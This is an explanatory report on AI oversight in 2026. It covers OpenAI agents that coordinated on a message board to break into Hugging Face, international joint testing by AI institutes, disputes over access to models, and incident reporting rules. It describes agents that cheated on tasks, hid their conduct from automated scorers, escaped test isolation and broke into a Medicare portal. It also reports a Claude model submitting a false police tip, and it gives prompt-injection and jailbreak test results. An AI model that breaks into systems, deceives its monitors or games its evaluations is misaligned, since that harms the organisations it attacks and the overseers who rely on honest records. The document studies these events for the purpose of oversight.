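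The brief appeared as an "advance unedited version" as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. It is reasonable for a warning body to publish early and correct later, as long as readers can see the corrections. The panel promises to keep earlier versions on the same page, much as WHO printed the old and new wording of its Ebola announcement together. At the end of September, the page still offered only the 21 September version, and the panel had not published a second brief. One small sign of haste is that the press release prints a sentence by panel member Qinghua Lu twice. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reproduced the repetition.

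### How the wording hardened

More people will have read coverage of the brief than the brief itself. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), makes several points more strongly than the panel's own summary of the brief and the passages that others quote from it. Some news reports made even stronger claims.

| Subject | Brief, as quoted or summarised | Press release | News coverage |
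|---|---|---|---|
| Future control | Stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones | Stopping them is no assurance that people can reliably control agents "today" | Hindustan Times repeats "today" |
| Concealment | Agents tried to hide their conduct from the evaluator and automated checks (Cooperativa, in Spanish) | Agents can "conceal their actions" | Hindustan Times repeats the general claim |
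| Safeguards | Several layers failed at once, so developers need to combine layers | "The traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" | Global Issues: "current firewalls" are "unravelling" |
| Remedies | Options for decision-makers, with no recommendations | Lu says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards" | Global Issues: the panel "called" for this |

The row on concealment matters most. METR found that whenever agents reasoned about altering their records, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The press release omits this detail and so suggests that the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff, which METR found no evidence of.

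"Unravelling" also goes beyond the evidence. OpenAI had not applied its usual protections to these tests, so those protections did not fail. The isolation of the test environment did fail, even though OpenAI had tested it beforehand, because the agents found previously unknown flaws. This is a serious weakness, but only in one layer of protection at one company. Hindustan Times attributes the sentence to the report, so its readers would take it for a scientific finding.

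The press release is more cautious elsewhere. It says AI safety "may be becoming" a shared security concern for countries, as well as a job for company management. Hindustan Times reported this as a rule that people "must no longer" treat AI safety merely as a corporate matter.

Some of the strong language comes from the brief itself, as well as from the press office. Cooperativa quotes the brief calling the agents' conduct malicious because they identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning and, according to the records, carried them out anyway. That evidence supports calling the conduct "knowing", but "malicious" usually implies a wish to do harm, and METR traced the attack to the agents trying to pass a test. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a more careful passage, in which the panel distinguishes a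 system that fails through lack of skill, which better training can fix, from one that pursues the wrong goal, which greater skill can make worse. The panel puts the agents in the second group because they worked together towards a goal that OpenAI had not given them.

### Bad goals or bad management

Bengio sees the incident as a warning about goals and says it raises "serious questions" about how developers train agents. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, considers it a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

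The agents' reasoning supports this interpretation. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and added, "Yet goal solution." OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. This finding is the strongest evidence that training was a cause, and OpenAI has little reason to invent it because it makes the company's methods look bad. But OpenAI published only charts and excerpts, and METR had agreed not to examine training.

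The computer scientist Yann LeCun and some security analysts see the incident as a failure of engineering or management instead. Recorded Future, a security company, points out that most of the techniques were familiar from human attacks. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up.

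OpenAI's report gives these critics plenty of support. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than any other task:

*(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times.*

Agents with solvable tasks mostly had no reason to look for help. Giving agents a safe way to stop, or removing broken tasks, might have prevented the incident. OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT.

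However, poor management explains why the agents succeeded better than it explains why they tried. A hundredfold reduction may also be too little when a company runs agents in large numbers. Suppose that one agent in 100 would attempt a break-in without safeguards, and one in 10,000 with them. If the company launches 20,000 agents, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one still makes the attempt is

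*1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.*

These rates are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents in July. One agent started the main message board, and one agent found the first working Hugging Face passwords. Safeguards therefore also have to stop one agent's misconduct from spreading to the rest.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted, so people can quote a true percentage either to stress the danger or to play it down. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. They were about 58% of the agents that used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The 90% figure can't describe agents in general, because most agents that reached the board were already looking for a way to cheat. Nor does the 3.5% figure show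 that the rest would have refused, since most of them never saw the board. Some agents did refuse, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't" after looking at what the others were doing.

Saxe also expects people to come to see the incident as an "inflection point" in AI safety. That view is compatible with criticism of OpenAI's planning, and the panel's press release also combines the two, describing neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and the agents' goals as the graver concern. The remaining disagreement is about what will happen once developers turn on all their safeguards. If bad management was the main cause, such break-ins should almost disappear. If training gives agents the wrong goals, break-ins should become rarer but keep recurring, and they should become harder to detect in more capable models. Testing the same models with full safeguards, and publishing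 the results whatever they are, would do more to settle this than rereading the July transcripts.

In July, Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* criticized the preliminary report for defining AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. The press release for the brief, which warns of agents that "adopt goals of their own", is open to the same criticism. Describing only what the agents did makes it easy to forget that OpenAI's staff chose the tasks, left the monitors off and did not follow up on the signs in May.

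### Was it a civilisation?

Some people described the agents on the message board as a "civilisation", and others objected that the word misleads. Besides swapping notes, the agents assigned jobs, used signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared equipment, and argued about tactics. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that started with this coordinator.

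But the agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. They were copies of a few models, so agreement among 700 of them means much less than agreement among 700 people would. Unlike a civilisation, they also depended entirely on OpenAI's computers. When a large share of the runs, including those of the attack's coordinators, ended early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish, activity fell sharply.

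The word "civilisation" can also lead people to dismiss the behaviour along with the exaggeration. When OpenAI's staff unknowingly erased the first message board, new agents built another within days. This did not require a lasting society of agents. The first board began in training runs and the second in cybersecurity tests, but agents arrived at much the same solution both times. It is therefore a mistake to believe that ending the July runs removed the problem.

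### What the panel could not check

Several of the most important questions depend on records or models that only OpenAI holds:

| Question | What the public has | What an outside examiner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did training cause the behaviour? | OpenAI's charts and excerpts | Training records, and earlier versions of the model to test |
| Would the main model do it again with safeguards on? | OpenAI's claim of a hundredfold reduction | The model itself; METR could not run it |
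| Would the monitors have caught it? | OpenAI's retrospective test | The monitors, and incidents that OpenAI did not use to improve them |
| What happened inside OpenAI after 13 July? | OpenAI's account | Transcripts and security logs for that week |
| Why did the signs in May lead nowhere? | OpenAI's admission that they should have | Interviews with staff, and internal messages |

OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring it applied when reviewing its training runs. It doesn't say whether it also used that knowledge in the monitors it tested retrospectively. If it did, the test shows only that the monitors can recognise an attack OpenAI already knew about.

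The main model is harder to examine. OpenAI blocked access to it after the incident and told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers could not use it. This is a sensible precaution, but it means nobody can reproduce the behaviour under controlled conditions. A few supervised runs on an isolated machine, with an outside examiner choosing the tasks, would answer the second question in the table without releasing the model.

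According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. A commenter on the forum LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* went further, asking for the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

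dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged experts from AI companies and national institutes to engage further. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he also called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight at an AI safety summit in Barbados. Until governments agree on one, investigators' access depends on what a company offers. OpenAI gave METR much more than it had to, including over a thousand transcripts. But it decided which weeks the investigators could study, and it would not have to respond to a UN panel member who asked about the other weeks.

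## Testing models across borders

Unlike the UN panel, national AI institutes have the staff and computers to run a model themselves. When one institute publishes a result, an institute in another country can check it by joining a shared exercise, getting the developer's permission to test the same model, or downloading the model if its weights are public.

### Levels of access

What testers can find out depends on how far into a model they can see:

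| Level of access | What a tester can do | What stays out of reach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that someone else produced | Mark and interpret answers | Rerunning a test or changing a prompt | Some members' part in joint exercises |
| The public version, after release | Send any prompt | Abilities that the developer's filters block | Anyone with an account |
| An unreleased version, by agreement | Measure abilities before customers have them, sometimes without safeguards | Whatever the developer leaves out of the agreement | AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra |
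| The weights | Run, retrain and inspect the model on one's own machines | Training records and the company's logs | Any open-weight model |

AISI often works at the third level. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that the versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that AISI tested in July 2026 were not on sale. In 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. A customer who repeated the challenge with the public versions might not see this behaviour, and couldn't tell whether AISI had made a mistake or safeguards had prevented it.

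Deep access doesn't make a tester independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods and publish without interference, to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. AISI can run almost any test it likes on a model it has been given, but it can't make the developer provide its next model.

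### Ten members and three exercises

The institutes' network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, as Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports. China is not among the ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

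The network has published three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge, in several languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages; cyber tasks |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed agents, with two unnamed models as judges | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages; cyber tasks |

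In the second exercise, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes produced 6,000 translated prompts, ran more than 130,000 cyber prompts and set 40 cyber tasks for agents, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. The most recent joint evidence therefore predates every model involved in the 2026 disputes.

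Members still meet, and in Seoul in 2026 they completed their first guidance on good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance, which covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, bring out a model's best performance and keep logs. Agreement on method is useful, but governments can't determine from it whether a particular claim about a model is true.

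### Inside the third exercise

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 fraud and leak tasks, half on each risk. Most came from public benchmarks. Some came from tests for chatbots, and the testers changed prompts that asked for instructions into orders for the agent to do the thing itself. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation.

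Members used both people and software to translate the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. The agents' tools were harder to translate because they are code, and programmers in many countries leave parts of their code in English. The translators tried to follow local practice. All the tools were simulated, so no real money moved when an agent agreed to send someone's money to a thief.

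Singapore then ran the tests on its own software, Moonshot. Two judge models marked each agent's record, including its reasoning and tool use. Human annotators then marked the same records and could refer to the judges' verdicts. This may have biased the annotators towards agreeing with the judges, which would make the judges look more accurate than they are.

The marking rules varied with the task. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it. Other tasks were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as one to send private data to a stranger. To pass these, the agent had to ignore the instruction without refusing the user's request. A third group contained traps that a careful assistant would notice, such as two contacts with the same name. In that case, the agent could pass by asking which contact the user meant.

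### Why institutes get different results

Small differences in method matter even when all testers have the same model weights. The first exercise used an open-weight model, yet the Korea AI Safety Institute lists the need to align methods as one of the exercise's main lessons. It lists the subjectivity of marking, imperfect translation and the limits of automated scoring as lessons from the second exercise.

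Marking requires some judgement because models often give mixed answers. In the second exercise, a model might warn a Kiswahili speaker that a request was dangerous but still supply part of the harmful instructions. One annotator may give more weight to the warning and another to the instructions. A written rule can settle such cases in advance, but two institutes with different rules will publish different scores for the same answers.

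Automated judges add errors of their own. Adan and colleagues report that in the third exercise the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The developer of one of the two judge models claimed support only for English, so errors were likely. Using automated judges to make multilingual testing cheaper is risky, because the languages in which an institute has the fewest human annotators are often the ones where the judges most need checking.

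Even the arithmetic can affect the result. Seah and colleagues define the score as

*pass rate = tasks marked as passes ÷ all tasks.*

On this definition, the total includes tasks that annotators couldn't mark, for example because of a technical failure. Suppose an agent passes 60 tasks out of 100, fails 20, and breaks down on the other 20. Its pass rate is 60%, but it would be 75% if the testers left out the breakdowns. Counting breakdowns in the total means that an institute with less reliable software would report a lower pass rate for the same model, making it look less safe. The measure of disagreement between human and machine markers leaves these cases out, so the two statistics cover different sets of tasks.

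The score can also mix dangerous behavior with incompetence, because an agent that can't use the tools fails the tasks with traps. A low score in Telugu might mean that the agent behaves dangerously in Telugu, or only that it doesn't understand the request. These problems have different remedies, and a reader needs the breakdown by type of failure to tell them apart.

Some differences in results are due to chance. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of the 79 fraud tasks, and two institutes test it in the same way. Their scores will still differ by ten tasks or more, about 13 percentage points, roughly 6% of the time. An institute that sees such a gap should repeat the runs before it claims that anyone made a mistake.

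The Seoul guidance addresses several of these problems by recommending that testers pay attention to model settings and scoring rules when they compare results. The third exercise would have been more useful if it had named its models. Seah and colleagues explain that its aim was to improve methods, not to rate products, but without the names, outsiders can't rerun the tests on the same agents. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the second exercise on its two models.

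### Who ran the tests

Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of all three joint exercises and found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results in each one. Australia ran independent tests in the second and third exercises. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations in the third. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber evaluations.

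No document shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya went from marking answers to writing tasks, but according to the records the lead ran those tasks, and the lead's framework determined how to score them. A lack of money alone can't explain this, because Canada is rich and had a similar role. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to run models.

If each institute uses its own software, nobody can tell whether a low score in Korean comes from the language or from the Korean set-up. Having one institute run every test removes that doubt. But a fault in Singapore's software would then affect every language, and the eight other signatures on the report wouldn't make such a fault less likely.

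Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. A smaller change would catch many of the same errors. The lead could run the full set of tests, and two other members could each rerun a random tenth on their own machines. With 158 tasks in nine languages and two agents, a tenth is about 280 runs, enough to reveal a serious fault.

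### The request to hold models back from Britain

Joint exercises have mostly used models that were already publicly available. An institute needs the developer's consent to test a private model before release. A British minister told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI tests models in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When an MP asked in January which companies had shared their latest models, the minister replied that the government gave no "running commentary". That policy later made it hard for outsiders to see how much access Britain had lost.

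In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same month, the United States temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which blocked foreign users from accessing them.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

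Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

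The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech that Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" and that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

The evidence for these claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 at its release | On the record: Anthropic said only US organisations had it, and AISI's director repeated this in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
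| The White House asked two developers to hold models back | Unnamed sources in Politico; an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| The request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Press reports only |
| Washington reversed the policy | The Telegraph; Narayan's speech supports it, but the White House did not immediately comment |
| AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | On the record, from Narayan |
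| AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November | On the record, from OpenAI |

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the third claim as fact. It may be true. Anthropic said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access", which suggests that the government had a say. But Anthropic didn't explain its decision, and Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have agreed to the request so far. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra a few days before Mythos 5.1 came out. If there was a policy covering every new model, either American testers had finished with Astra first or OpenAI didn't follow the policy.

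Other reports overstated the request itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says the administration had blocked access by any testing body outside the United States, but Politico had described only a request that two companies delay one institute's access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan avoided admitting such a loss by using the word "retain".

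Argon is also weak evidence for the reversal, because Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. OpenAI was, so its later statement about GPT-6.2 Astra, which TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* relays, is much better evidence. It shows that one of the two companies could share an unreleased model with Britain again, though not that Anthropic has done so.

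The American case for going first has some merit, because sharing a model that can find unknown flaws in government systems is dangerous until those flaws are fixed. The harm from testing in sequence depends on whether the developer's release date leaves time for a second review. Suppose a model is ready 30 days before its launch, American tests take 20 days and British tests take 15. If the two institutes test at the same time, both finish at least ten days before the launch. If Britain has to wait for the American tests to end, it finishes five days after the launch, too late for its findings to change the release.

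Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In October, Britain also renewed and strengthened its AI security partnership with Canada, promising regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and testing methods. *Great Britain*, the St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the announcement, says the two countries will also explore coordinated evaluations. Canada can't give Britain access to Anthropic's models, but two institutes that share methods and results lose less when one of them is shut out.

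### Testing a rival's open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so no government can ask its developer to withhold it. This makes Chinese open-weight models the easiest foreign models to check, and American and British institutes have both tested them.

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that the American models performed better, especially on software engineering and cyber tasks. The largest differences were in security. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

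CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also scored how often each model repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered misleading, and China is unlikely to accept a rival government's assessment of its models' political accuracy. The objection is weaker for some findings than for others, because whether a model followed a planted instruction to send a phishing email is a factual question, while deciding which political statements are misleading involves CAISI's own judgement.

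DeepSeek had published its own assessment of R1's safety in *Nature* two weeks earlier. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly similar to that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and said that the risk-control system on its own service raised the rating to superior. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content and that people could retrain a public model to remove its protections.

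These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different products. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get DeepSeek's filters, so tests of the model without them are the right guide for a company that plans to run it on its own servers, but they are weak evidence about DeepSeek's app. The admission about jailbreaks is also stronger evidence than the claim of superior safety, because DeepSeek gained nothing by admitting the problem.

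The 8% figure for the American models needs care too. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who reworded a request ten times would succeed at least once with probability

*1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%.*

The American models' safeguards were clearly stronger against a single attempt, but their advantage against a persistent attacker would have been much smaller than the gap between 94% and 8%. None of these figures applies to DeepSeek's newer models.

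### Four to seven months

In a more recent estimate, from July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller difference in ability, because the leading models may be improving faster. The difference in the length of task that models can handle is roughly

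*2^(lag ÷ doubling time).*

The midpoints of the two ranges are eight months and five and a half months. If the doubling time was 8 months in 2025, as AISI first estimated, and 4.7 months in 2026, as it estimated later, the leading models could handle tasks 2.0 times as long in 2025 and 2.3 times as long in 2026, so the gap in ability grew slightly. If the doubling time was 4.7 months throughout, the gap shrank from 3.3 times to 2.3 times. The second calculation fits AISI's revised trend better, since that trend starts in late 2024. But the July estimate is based on two open models and may not hold for the latest jumps in cyber ability.

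Defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If the lag held, an open model with similar cyber skills would appear between early January and early April 2027, and no government could then restrict who used it. A ministry that relies on a restricted release for protection should plan for that protection to last only months.

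Testers who are most familiar with American models may fail to get the best performance out of Chinese ones, which would make the Chinese lag look longer than it is. Britain is less of a direct competitor to China than the United States is, but it is an American ally, and its institute depends on American companies for access to their models. A Chinese laboratory could address doubts about the testers' skill and impartiality by running the same open models with more effort and publishing a better score. Chinese testers have no equivalent way to check American claims about the newest American models, because the developers keep the weights private.

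A third country could reduce the suspicion by running the tests. If CAISI and a Chinese institute each proposed half of the tests and Singapore ran all of them on downloaded weights, neither side could limit the tests to tasks that favor its own companies. Singapore has run multilingual tests for the network twice, so it already has the software.

### What each route is worth

| | Joint exercises | Early access by agreement | Testing open weights |
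|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Leads run the models; some members see only outputs | Unreleased versions, sometimes with safeguards off | The full model, but not its training records |
| Independence | Leads set the rules and the scoring | The tester chooses tests, but the developer can end access | No permission needed; the tester may have a national interest |
| Reproducibility | Good for named open models, poor for unnamed ones | Only for others with the same access | Good, if testers publish their prompts and settings |
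| Political fragility | Moderate: a member can stay away, as the United States did in 2025 | High: one reported request put access in doubt | Low, as long as developers keep publishing weights |

Dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the newest private models, where access is easiest to lose and results are hardest to reproduce. Tests of open-weight models are much easier to trust, but they usually reveal a capability months after it appeared in private models, which makes them less useful for early warning.

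### States with no institute

Most countries have no institute and no agreement with a developer. They can read what AISI and CAISI publish, but they can't choose what those institutes test. For instance, AISI's cyber ranges imitate company networks, so a government worried about fraud in its own language will learn little from them.

Such a government can test open models itself, and a modest test need not cost much. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours on advanced chips for one speech recognition study. SAfriSenti, a South African project, combined its university's hardware with rented cloud services and had no outside funding. These two were the most independent of the 12 because they controlled both the design of their tests and the resources to run them. Projects that designed their own tests but relied on credits from AI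 or cloud companies were only partly independent.

The largest open models need far more hardware than these projects had. None of the 12 describes a permanent facility for testing new models as they come out, or access to a model before its release. A small state can therefore learn whether a model already in use is unsafe in its main language, but it can't expect to warn anyone before the model is released.

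For private models, a state could write the tasks and have someone else run them, as Kenya did. This would be more useful if the state sent the same tasks to two institutes with access and told neither what the other had found. It would need to agree on the scoring rules beforehand and keep the tasks unpublished so that developers couldn't train on them. If AISI and CAISI returned similar results, the state would have some corroboration without needing access to the model itself. Both institutes might still miss the same things, or have received a version that differed from the one on sale, so the state should repeat a few harmless tasks on the public version after release.

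## Incident reports and formal alerts in the EU, the OECD and the United States

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Testing by a national institute could not have shortened that delay, because Australia needed the company to report the break-in. It is doubtful that any law required the company to do so.

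Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. The agent was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. The portal's server would carry out instructions that users sent through its public page, even if they had no account or password. The agent used this flaw to read program files and settings, list other files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

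OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face incident. It then emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security reports from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, graded its impact as "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in on 19 September, nine days after the email.

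Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September and called the way OpenAI had notified the government "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he had come to think "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

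### Who had to tell Australia

Cybersecurity laws usually require the organisation that suffered a break-in to report it, but Services Australia couldn't report one it didn't know about. Kwon said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that OpenAI was following a standard it had devised for its own voluntary disclosures.

A Californian law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare case doesn't obviously qualify.

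The EU's rules come closer. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, turns this into deadlines. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

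| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

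Under a five-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not "serious" because the victim had graded it as low impact, and it is unclear how far the duty extends to an unreleased model in an internal run. A report made on time would still have gone to European authorities, not to Australia.

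To close this gap, the Australian government plans to make AI companies report such incidents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). Reporting to the Directorate matters because the affected organisation may be slow to pass a warning on, as Services Australia was.

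### A deadline can't start before discovery

Anthropic had a similar case a month after the Medicare break-in. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model was inventing sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it.

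Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) gives the dates on which Anthropic found the tip and told the police, which allow a comparison with the Medicare case:

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | 18 July |
| Developer knew | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Victim heard | 10 September | 7 October |
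| Days to discover | At most 55 | 72 |
| Days from discovery to notice | At least 29 | 9 |

A five-day deadline would have shortened the delay by at least 24 days in the Medicare case but by only four in Philadelphia, where most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident. Deadlines that start at discovery can also reward a company for not looking for incidents, since it has nothing to report until it finds one. They work only if companies must also monitor agents and search past records.

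OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on such searches, using its models to go through about 50 petabytes of data. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by early October. Monitoring agents as they run is faster. Kwon said real-time monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

### The EU's qualified alert

The AI Act also lets independent experts raise an alarm without waiting for a company's report. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect one of two things:

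- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level;
- a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The second ground allows the panel to point out a powerful model that the Commission has overlooked. If the Commission agrees, the provider takes on extra duties, including incident reporting.

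An alert must set out the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company, and it can include information the panel gathered itself. The panel can issue an alert on suspicion, without proof, which suits a system that has to act on weak evidence. The Act leaves the detailed procedure to rules that the Commission adopted in March 2025. Because the panel issues alerts as a body, one member's hunch is unlikely to cause a false alarm, but a specialist with an urgent worry must first persuade colleagues.

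The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. If it does, it informs the board of member states and can then demand documents and other information from the company. It can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's interface or for deeper access, including to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can call on the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. WHO can also act on unofficial information about an outbreak, but it has no comparable way to punish a refusal.

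These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, too late for the break-ins of June and July. OpenAI had logged the Medicare case by 12 August. Press accounts of the year's incidents mention no qualified alert, but there may have been one, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish it.

The panel would have been little help to Australia in any case. It can ask the Commission to request information, but it needs a reason to ask, and only OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in before September. Alerts are better suited to patterns across several public cases, such as agents from different developers escaping from tests in similar ways. An expert panel could recognise such a pattern before any single company's report revealed it.

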